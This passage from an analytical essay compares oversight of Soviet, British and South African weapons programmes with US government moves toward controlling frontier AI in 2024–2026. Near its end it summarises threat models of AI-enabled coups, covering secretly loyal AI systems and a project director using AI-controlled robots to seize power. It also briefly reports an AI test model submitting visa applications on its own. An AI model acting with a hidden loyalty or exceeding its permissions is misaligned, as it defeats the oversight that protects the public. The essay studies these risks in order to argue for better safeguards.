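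A Soviet test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a young girl. That evening Sakharov proposed a toast that the bombs should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that the people who made the weapons would have no say in their use.

Sakharov's first public objection to nuclear testing suited the government. In 1957 Kurchatov asked him to write against an American plan for a "clean" bomb that would leave less fallout. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* explains that Sakharov used the biological data then available to estimate the harm from radioactive carbon, which even a clean bomb would produce. He calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 6,600 people worldwide over 8,000 years. Like Gofman and Tamplin a decade later, he assumed that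 no dose was too small to do harm. Nikita Khrushchev, who now led the country, personally approved a popular version for magazines that the state distributed abroad and Soviet readers could not get. Abroad, the article made the Americans look irresponsible for continuing to test.

Sakharov then applied the argument to Soviet tests. In September 1958, with Moscow about to end its six-month pause in testing, he gave Kurchatov a plan for doing without tests. The passage of his memoirs reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) lists the main steps: redesign the new weapons so that the military could deploy them untested, invest in computers, and find ways to model a weapon's functions without a full explosion. The United States adopted much the same approach in the 1990s and called it stockpile stewardship. Kurchatov agreed and flew to Yalta to persuade Khrushchev, who rejected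 the plan. Sakharov heard that Kurchatov never regained Khrushchev's trust.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that testing would resume after a pause of almost three years. Sakharov passed him a note asking whether this would do irreparable harm to disarmament talks. Khrushchev spent at least half an hour at dinner telling him that he was poking his nose where it didn't belong. "Leave politics to us," he said. Sakharov returned to work and led the development of the largest bomb ever exploded. He halved its power to limit the harm, but sakharov.space still puts the test at 57 megatons. At that yield, Sakharov's own formula for estimating deaths from nuclear tests implied about 375,000 eventual deaths. The government gave him his third Hero of Socialist Labour medal.

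The tests of September 1962 upset Sakharov more, because he could see no military reason for one of them. Two rival laboratories had designed nearly identical warheads, much as Livermore and Los Alamos competed in the United States. Sakharov offered to cancel his laboratory's test if the other laboratory tested first. The first test succeeded, but the minister in charge, Yefim Slavsky, scheduled the second anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, and Slavsky moved the explosion forward by several hours to prevent any interference. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept.

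He had more success the next year. Viktor Adamsky, a colleague at Sarov, suggested banning tests everywhere except underground, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev made the offer in July 1963, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. The Atomic Heritage Foundation credits Sakharov's concern with influencing Khrushchev, and AIP goes further, writing that he convinced the leadership to accept. This probably overstates his part, because Khrushchev had his own reasons to want the treaty. He had turned down a similar partial ban that President Eisenhower proposed years earlier, but the Cuban missile crisis had since frightened both governments. A ban that left out underground tests also needed no foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and let the laboratories carry on.

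The authorities removed Sakharov from secret work in July 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared in the West. He became the country's best-known dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980 the government banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for nearly seven years.

Sakharov could telephone the head of government, which gave him better access to power than almost any American scientist had. But when Khrushchev said no, he had no one else to appeal to, whereas Gofman and Tamplin could at least turn to a senator. No Soviet legislator or judge could have ordered Slavsky to delay a test, and no newspaper would have reported that he had brought one forward.

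### Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s a network called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons research. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory growing anthrax, unlike a large nuclear test, gives off no signal that other countries can detect unless something goes wrong.

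In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. For two decades, the people who could have exposed the Soviet government's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention were all subject to that government.

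### Britain's hidden budgets

Britain had a free press, an elected Parliament and a cabinet that was supposed to decide major questions together, but Winston Churchill kept the wartime bomb project secret from nearly all his ministers. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* recounts that when his minister for the project suggested in March 1944 that other ministers should be told about it, Churchill wrote "I do not agree". He initialled Britain's consent to the use of the bomb against Japan on 1 July 1945, four days before a general election, and the Cabinet never discussed the decision.

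Clement Attlee, who won that election, consulted colleagues, but only a few. On 8 January 1947, at the only meeting of the committee GEN 163, he and five other ministers decided to build a British bomb. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) says it was "no coincidence" that the spending ministers were absent, because the country could not afford the project. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had already said that Britain must have the bomb "whatever it costs".

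Two months earlier, Parliament had passed an Atomic Energy Act that gave a minister broad powers over the technology, but nobody asked Parliament to approve a weapon. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the first public disclosure to 12 May 1948 and calls it oblique. The defence minister, answering a question, said that atomic weapons were among the modern weapons under development and declined to say more. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee's government had hidden about £100 million of spending from Parliament. Roosevelt's government had likewise hidden the cost of the Manhattan Project from most of Congress.

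Attlee had reasons to hurry, since the American law of 1946 had cut Britain off from the project it had helped to start, and NATO did not yet exist. He would probably have won a vote. In November 1945 Churchill had told the Commons that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and no one had challenged him. But by keeping the decision secret, ministers avoided having to defend its cost in public, when the money could have gone to housing or industry.

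Ministers later became more open about some decisions. Churchill's whole Cabinet debated the hydrogen bomb in 1954, and the government announced it the following February. Ministers were secretive again about Chevaline, an upgrade meant to get Britain's Polaris missiles past the defences around Moscow. Labour and Conservative governments pursued it from the late 1960s through the 1970s without telling Parliament what it cost.

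Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, disclosed on 24 January 1980 that the figure was about £1,000 million. A week later, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates, he told the Labour MP Michael Meacher that development was nearly complete and spending was past its peak. He refused to give yearly figures because they might reveal the timetable. In May a minister gave the House of Lords a similar refusal, but named the part of the defence budget that had carried the money (Hansard, 1980). The system entered service in the summer of 1982 (Hansard, 1983), so Parliament learned the price when cancelling would have saved relatively little.

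Pym's statement came less than nine months after a change of government. Elections repeatedly gave British opposition politicians access to the programme's secrets and the authority to cancel it, while in Moscow nobody outside the ruling group had either. The British politicians never cancelled the programme. Labour's 1964 manifesto gave the impression that Polaris might be cancelled, but Harold Wilson then persuaded his Cabinet to keep it.

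### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's programme was smaller and more secret. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, said the government had decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent because it feared Soviet expansion in the region and could not count on outside help. The head of government controlled the work directly, a state arms company called Armscor carried it out, and only some ministers knew. If the country was in serious danger, the government planned to reveal the bombs privately to a power such as the United States, hoping it would intervene. Armscor had finished six of the seven planned bombs when de Klerk became president in 1989.

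By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk decided that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations, and early in 1990 the government ordered their destruction. Others have often suspected that the white minority government, which was about to lose power, also did not want a Black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons, but his speech did not mention this motive.

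Secrecy made the reversal easy. Few people had built careers on the bombs, and no town or political party was known to depend on them. Voters had never heard of the deterrent, so they could not accuse de Klerk of leaving them defenceless. He had to persuade only a handful of officials who worked for him, unlike President Carter, who had failed even to stop American nuclear tests. South Africa also had only six bombs, which are much easier to give up than thousands.

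But a president who wanted more bombs could have ordered them just as quietly, and secrecy made it harder to find out afterwards what had happened. The government destroyed the design documents along with the weapons. It appointed a physics professor, W. L. Mouton, to check that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for, but he reported to the government that had hired him. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning the bombs. In September 1992 international inspectors reported that they had found no sign that its list of nuclear materials was incomplete, but they still did not officially know what the material had been for.

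According to South African History Online, the government at first hoped never to admit to the programme. Foreign suspicion that it was hiding enriched uranium made secrecy untenable, and the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) judged that de Klerk spoke in order to end the scrutiny. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) recalls that most members of Parliament had expected news about the constitution. He then opened the sites and records to the inspectors. That September the International Atomic Energy Agency found it reasonable to conclude that the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium matched what its pilot plant could have made. This was good evidence that no bombs remained, but it could not settle other disputes, such as whether Israel had helped. The Independent reported claims that it had, which de Klerk denied.

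### Who could have stopped them

The four questions give different answers for each group that might have restrained these programmes.

| Who might have objected | What did they know? | Were they independent? | Could they stop it? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons scientists | The designs and the likely harm | No, the state controlled their work and liberty | Only by persuading the leader | Failed in 1958, 1961 and 1962; helped with the 1963 treaty |
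| British Parliament | Very little before 1948; Chevaline's cost only from 1980 | Partly, since the government usually led the majority | Yes, by refusing money or removing the government | No |
| South African Parliament | Nothing official until 1993 | Partly, and it excluded the Black majority | In law, by refusing money | No, the bombs had already gone |
| International inspectors in South Africa | The material from 1991, the weapons programme from 1993 | Yes | No, but they could report a false declaration | Their scrutiny helped to force the disclosure |

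Britain's Parliament had the strongest legal powers of the four legislatures but got little from them, because no law required ministers to tell it about the bomb. The American Act of 1946 did require the government to inform the Joint Committee, and courts later enforced environmental law against the Commission. These were the restraints that depended most on American institutions. Hiding spending did not depend on the political system, since Roosevelt and Attlee both did it in working democracies. The Joint Committee's record also shows that a better-informed legislature did not necessarily mean a smaller arsenal.

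Three countries are too few to separate the effect of institutions from the effect of foreign threats. Stalin faced an American monopoly on the bomb, while de Klerk gave up his weapons as the threat to South Africa receded. A South African president with hostile troops on the border might have kept them under any constitution. The records are also uneven. Soviet files stayed closed for more than forty years, and much of Sakharov's story rests on his own memoirs. Even the British minutes, which historians can now read, leave out Bevin's demand for a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". A scientist who had been in the room made the remark public when he repeated it on television in 1982.

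All three governments built a bomb, so the comparison also leaves out countries where opponents may have prevented one. Swedes argued openly about their country's weapons programme from the 1950s, and the government gave it up in the 1960s without building a bomb.

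## 2024–2026: Steps towards government control of frontier AI

The American government kept the atomic bomb out of public debate until it had used one. By contrast, Americans have argued openly about a government AI project since June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that one would exist by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his Situational Awareness series, he expected the government to be frightened into action in 2026 or 2027 by something like an AI hacking critical systems by itself. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

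Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the state, perhaps resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the government had to own the companies. He thought start-ups could not stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and he did not want a chief executive to command what might become the world's most powerful weapon. He argued that laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders had long restrained American military power, while the special governance structures of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

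Aschenbrenner's faith in the chain of command is easier to justify for generals than for presidents, who by the 1950s could order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. He did see part of the problem. In a footnote he wrote that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, though in fact seven legislators and one of Roosevelt's vice presidents had. He said the country "probably shouldn't repeat" that secrecy and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. But he left the design of the checks to others and remarked that hardly anyone was working on it.

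In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of thinking). Legislators would therefore have known what they were funding, unlike nearly all of those who voted to fund the atomic bomb.

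*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. If that is true, the case for government help with security is strong. But Groves used a similar argument to keep Congress away from his plants, and Soviet spies got into Los Alamos anyway.

### What the government owns in the Genesis Mission

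The government's own large AI project is more modest than the one Aschenbrenner predicted. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to build one AI platform for scientific research. Its stated goal is to "solve the most challenging problems of this century", according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP*. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, AI models and what TRT World describes as the world's largest collection of federally curated scientific data.

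The government owns the data and the laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons, but depends on companies for much of the rest. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described the mission as connecting the data with "the most advanced American AI", which private developers make. The order gave the department 90 days to survey its computing resources, including those it could get through partnerships with industry.

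Under Genesis, the government uses frontier AI but does not build it, so Genesis falls short of a state-run AI project. When a laboratory runs a company's model, the company has still decided how the model behaves and whose instructions it puts first, unless the contract changes that.

The energy secretary, a civilian, leads Genesis, and Congress can refuse to pay for it. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* points out that the order identified no budget or source of appropriations, so the Energy Department would need new money or permission to move existing funds. The War Department also started work on the bomb with money that Congress had approved under general headings. Genesis differs in that any member of Congress can read the order and ask what the project costs. Judging the results may be harder, since the order set deadlines for building the platform but no measurable scientific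 targets.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

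Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the next steps on a court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later a senior official ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached an agreement without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

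In jhallard's hypothetical version of the dispute, the military forces Anthropic to retrain its model. Hegseth didn't need to do that while another supplier would accept his terms. Competition between developers left Anthropic free to refuse but made its refusal much less effective.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended one of them. She wrote that punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August she ruled the designation unlawful. The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s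 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in the department's systems as a national security risk. That month the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The department said it wanted to be able to use the models for every lawful purpose. An elected government has a good claim to this, since Amodei was not elected, and commanders would not want a supplier to decide what their software will do in a war. But the department writes some of the rules on what is lawful. In early June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on military and intelligence AI. According to *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026), he gave Hegseth 90 days to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons. The memorandum emphasised civil liberties and accountability, but its main purpose was to speed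 up the adoption of AI.

Trump also told defence and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors, ExecutiveGov reports. This would protect the agencies against a supplier that fails, overcharges or objects.

The department was under civilian control throughout the dispute, and the demand for fewer limits came from the civilian in charge. Congress could settle the matter more firmly by restricting surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, which would bind the department whichever AI model it bought.

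Anthropic's refusal was a form of dissent by the people who built the technology. The company was freer than the Chicago scientists of 1945, because it could take its case to reporters and judges. But it did not know much about how the military was using its model. In June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have violated the company's limits.

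### Early access and the export order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its stated goal was to promote innovation while protecting government and private computers from attack. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text was almost identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Outsiders therefore had eleven days to discuss the plan before it took effect.

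The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", which officials help select.

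This arrangement concerns what a model can do and who gets to use it first. The order has no provision on whose instructions a model should follow. Still, officials who see a model early and help decide who else may use it have a chance to ask for changes.

A serving general or admiral has always run the NSA, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as central to the framework. A military officer therefore decides, after consulting civilian officials, which private models the framework covers. This is only a small exception to civilian control, because the director answers to a civilian secretary and developers do not have to take part.

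Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, but he left the departments' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers in a letter of 12 June, which kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market until 1 July.

The letter's stated goal was to control foreign access. Congress had no vote on it, because it had already given the executive branch power over exports. To narrow that power, Congress would need to pass a new law, probably over a president's objections. The officials involved were civilians, so civilian control offered no protection to anyone who thought the order was a mistake.

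The government now runs the early-access reviews from the Commerce Department and has used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Officials have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If the tests were published, a developer could train a model to hide what it can do, and hackers might learn which weaknesses matter most. But those reasons do not apply to basic rules, such as which models qualify and what conditions officials may attach to a release. The Atomic Energy Commission also had real secrets to protect, and it used the same secrecy system to hide reports that might have brought lawsuits. Nobody has shown that officials are hiding anything similar about AI. But unless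 the rules are published, a developer's competitors cannot tell whether it received special treatment, and members of Congress who have not seen them cannot tell whether the reviews have stayed within their stated purpose.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has responded to the risks of AI mainly by asking companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies promised independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

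The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

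Scott Kupor, the federal government's personnel director, believes that outside audits and reports to boards can be as powerful as government oversight, because ignoring them could have severe consequences under securities law. That may well make directors pay attention, but securities law mainly protects investors, who might be content with a model that gives one political party an unfair advantage. The companies also choose the auditors, who may therefore not be independent. Critics had the same reason to doubt the result when the Commission sent its own officials to find out whether Livermore had punished Gofman and Tamplin.

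Kupor is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in a social media post on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

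Trump said the Force would keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gives a narrower aim. These goals can conflict, and no statute ranks them. If the Force came to favour one company or faction, critics would have no purpose set in law to judge its conduct against.

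The Force has little legal basis beyond what appears to be the president's authority to organise his own officials, which does not require a vote in Congress. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify what powers it would have or who would oversee it. The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include whom a model obeys.

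The members have considerable power through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, Michael's department buys AI, and Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies. Companies therefore have reason to heed a warning from them even if the Force can't issue orders. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In a message to all AI companies, the leaders said that late reports and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

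Michael is responsible for building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other failures. Someone in government should probably receive these reports, since few outsiders would otherwise learn of the failures, but he is an awkward choice. During the dispute over Claude, he publicly urged Anthropic to let the Defense Department decide how to use it, and a company may hesitate to report its failures to an official who is also negotiating its contracts.

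All four leaders are civilians in posts that require Senate confirmation. Aschenbrenner would have wanted the Senate to confirm them for their roles in the Force as well, but it did not. Congress can call them to testify, but no law requires the Force to report to a committee without being asked. The 1946 Act required that of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Curi reports some disagreement inside the administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, and Michael worry that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. Such disagreement can expose a bad plan before officials carry it out, but all four serve the president, who can end the debate whenever he likes. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win.

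### The argument over ownership

None of these measures makes the government an owner of a frontier developer. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies. Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, although he has described them as a partnership.

A stake of that size would affect a model's goals mainly through the shares' voting rights. If a cabinet secretary voted the shares, the president would gain great influence over the company's board and, through it, over the model specification. An independent trustee might instead use the votes to resist a president. The public would own half of the company either way, so the size of the stake matters less than who votes the shares and who can dismiss that person.

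The Congressional Research Service has raised constitutional doubts about a compulsory stake. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so taking half of several very valuable companies would cost an enormous amount. A president also could not easily bypass Congress by seizing the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him.

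Full nationalisation would probably face more checks than the measures of 2026 did. Congress would have to debate it, fund it and decide who was in charge, and the owners could challenge it in court. Hegseth excluded Anthropic using only a contract dispute and an existing law, and the Commerce Department acted with only a letter. Officials may be acquiring much of the influence that nationalisation would give them without a takeover bill, so people who fear state control of AI could miss it if they watch only for such a bill.

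Supporters of public ownership argue from different starting points. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, has argued for nationalisation. The proposal on Schneier on Security is a plan for what to do with OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. Aschenbrenner came to support a government project from the opposite political direction. He called himself a believer in the private sector who would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in an industry, but he made an exception for advanced AI because he expected it to decide wars.

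Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, is among the opponents. The institute's evidence of corruption in state companies is a good reason to worry about who would run a nationalised developer. Sacks distrusts even much milder intervention. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would suit it. Companies sometimes seek rules that burden their rivals. But over the following year the government excluded Anthropic from military work and forced two of its models off the market, which suggests that any such strategy was failing.

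Kupor's more practical objection is that AI changes so quickly that a fixed set of rules would soon be obsolete and might do unintended harm. This is a fair criticism of detailed technical standards. It applies much less to a law that sets who may give a model orders, or who must tell Congress when those orders change, because neither rule depends on how the model works.

Opponents of state ownership also have to explain why private control would be better, since it too leaves a few people in charge. A handful of executives decide what the most capable models will refuse to do, and Anthropic could abandon its limits on surveillance without asking anyone outside the company. Aschenbrenner thought that if private companies controlled superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government.

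The best argument for keeping AI development private is that developers can check one another and the government can check all of them. Customers can choose another model, staff can move to a competitor, and a regulator can punish a company without damaging its own project. These protections are weaker in an industry with so few leading developers, and the Anthropic dispute showed that competition can also help a customer who wants fewer limits. But public ownership would put the regulator's independence at risk, because the government would be overseeing its own project. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and judge its safety, and Congress took two decades to separate those jobs.

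## How an AI project could come to serve its controllers instead of the public

A government that owns or directs an AI project still has to get its aims into the model, mainly through training. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it knowledge and skills but no dependable way to choose between conflicting instructions. They then have people or other AI models grade its answers, and adjust it to produce more answers that would get high grades. The model specification sets the standard for the grading.

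*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude with automated feedback that rewarded answers consistent with a short list of principles. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a 79-page "constitution" that also explains the reasons for its rules, hoping that a model that understood them would handle new situations better.

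Training a model to follow a specification is imprecise. When OpenAI rewrote its specification on 29 October 2026, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A specification is therefore good evidence of what a developer wants but weaker evidence of what the model will do.

### Whose orders come first

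OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by level. Root rules, which can appear only in the specification and its detailed policies, come first. Next come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. The model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict, but default to doing nothing if both are root rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 rewrite with an earlier version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

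If a police force builds a search tool on the model, the force is the developer and its officers are the users, so an officer cannot override the force's settings, and the force cannot override a root rule. The scheme has no separate level for governments or the public.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI has good reason for this, because a model that acted on its private idea of what society needs would be hard to control. But the public then benefits only if the people who write the root rules intend it to.

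OpenAI does say that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and it promises not to allow their use for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in the new version. The company applies them to all deployments, so on paper they cover the Pentagon, although OpenAI's agreement with the department lacks the limits that Anthropic had wanted. Outsiders cannot check how the model behaves in a classified system.

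Anthropic's constitution ranks the company first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. It also requires Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks it to. Abiri quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Military models might therefore not be trained to refuse such requests.

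Both companies' rules can restrain someone who gives the model an order, but not someone who can rewrite the specification and retrain the model. OpenAI's new version requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Developers need this because a model may have picked up the wrong goals, and one that resisted correction would be dangerous. But a model that accepts correction from its present owner will probably accept it from the next one too, including a government that has just taken over the company.

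China's government sets some of the top rules for AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. Chinese developers can write their own specifications, but the measures take precedence over them. The measures are public, so anyone can see whose values come first, though Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who wrote them. Like Anthropic's constitution, the measures may not cover the state's own uses, because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

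### A specification written in secret

In a secret state-run project, the director and the project's lawyers would probably draft the specification, and the officials above them would approve it. Some engineers would have to read it to train the model, but fewer people would need to read it as AI took over more of the training.

Officials would have a legitimate reason to classify the document, since an enemy who knew what a military model would refuse to do could plan around it. But classification would also hide any clause that ranked a president's orders above a court's. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its plutonium reports from the public partly because it feared lawsuits, and such a clause would be at least as embarrassing to officials as those reports were.

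Some of this secrecy may already exist. Abiri suggests there may be no published rules for the models Anthropic supplies to the military. He also notes that Anthropic's constitution played no part in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, where the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons came from a contract.

Abiri objects more broadly to a company settling these questions, however thoughtfully it does so. An article in Lawfare makes the related point that a "constitution" normally means a document that limits rulers to protect the people they rule. A state-run project would not automatically be better, because a secret document written by officials has no more public consent than one written by a company, and the public cannot even read it.

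Members of the public can help write such a document. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI. Roughly half of their principles overlapped with the company's own list. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on the company's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri objects that the 2026 constitution does not refer to the experiment. A similar panel would find it harder to write principles for a military model, because its members would need security clearances to learn what the model was for.

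### Three routes to a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how control of AI could lead to control of a country. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They were writing about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

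One route is open loyalty to a leader, in which an army or a ministry replaces its staff with AI trained to obey whoever is in charge. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials facing a hostile power hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. The leader's demand would be difficult to oppose because it would sound like ordinary civilian control.

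The second route is hidden loyalty. An AI could appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, as a spy does. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary, though an official or a foreign government could also benefit. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would still be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would be watching the work. Testers might also miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI were weaker than that of the project they were testing.

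The third way this could happen is through exclusive access to the most capable AI. If everyone had equally capable AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. But rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and a government could merge those that remain. Access could also narrow inside a project. Managers would have good safety reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from most employees, while a chief executive or head of state could insist on an exemption. The few people with access could then plan a takeover with better AI advice than anyone trying to stop them, and might conceal how capable their AI had become.

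Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented national project that the US government launches in 2030. Its director fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and secretly makes the AI systems loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses the army's robots to take over the government. The story shows that civilian control would not be enough to prevent a coup, since the director is a civilian, and that someone could capture a project while believing that he was protecting the public from it. It cannot show how probable a coup is.

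### What changes when nobody has to cooperate

Even dictators need soldiers, clerks and engineers, and those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. Governments with atomic bombs still needed people to read letters, collect taxes and guard prisons, and building a bomb took thousands of people. Stalin had to leave Soviet physics alone in 1952 because he needed the physicists. Their letter to Beria would have carried much less weight if AI had been able to do their work.

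If the head of an intelligence agency ordered it to search ten million private messages without warrants and build files on people who organised lawful protests, the order would be plainly illegal.

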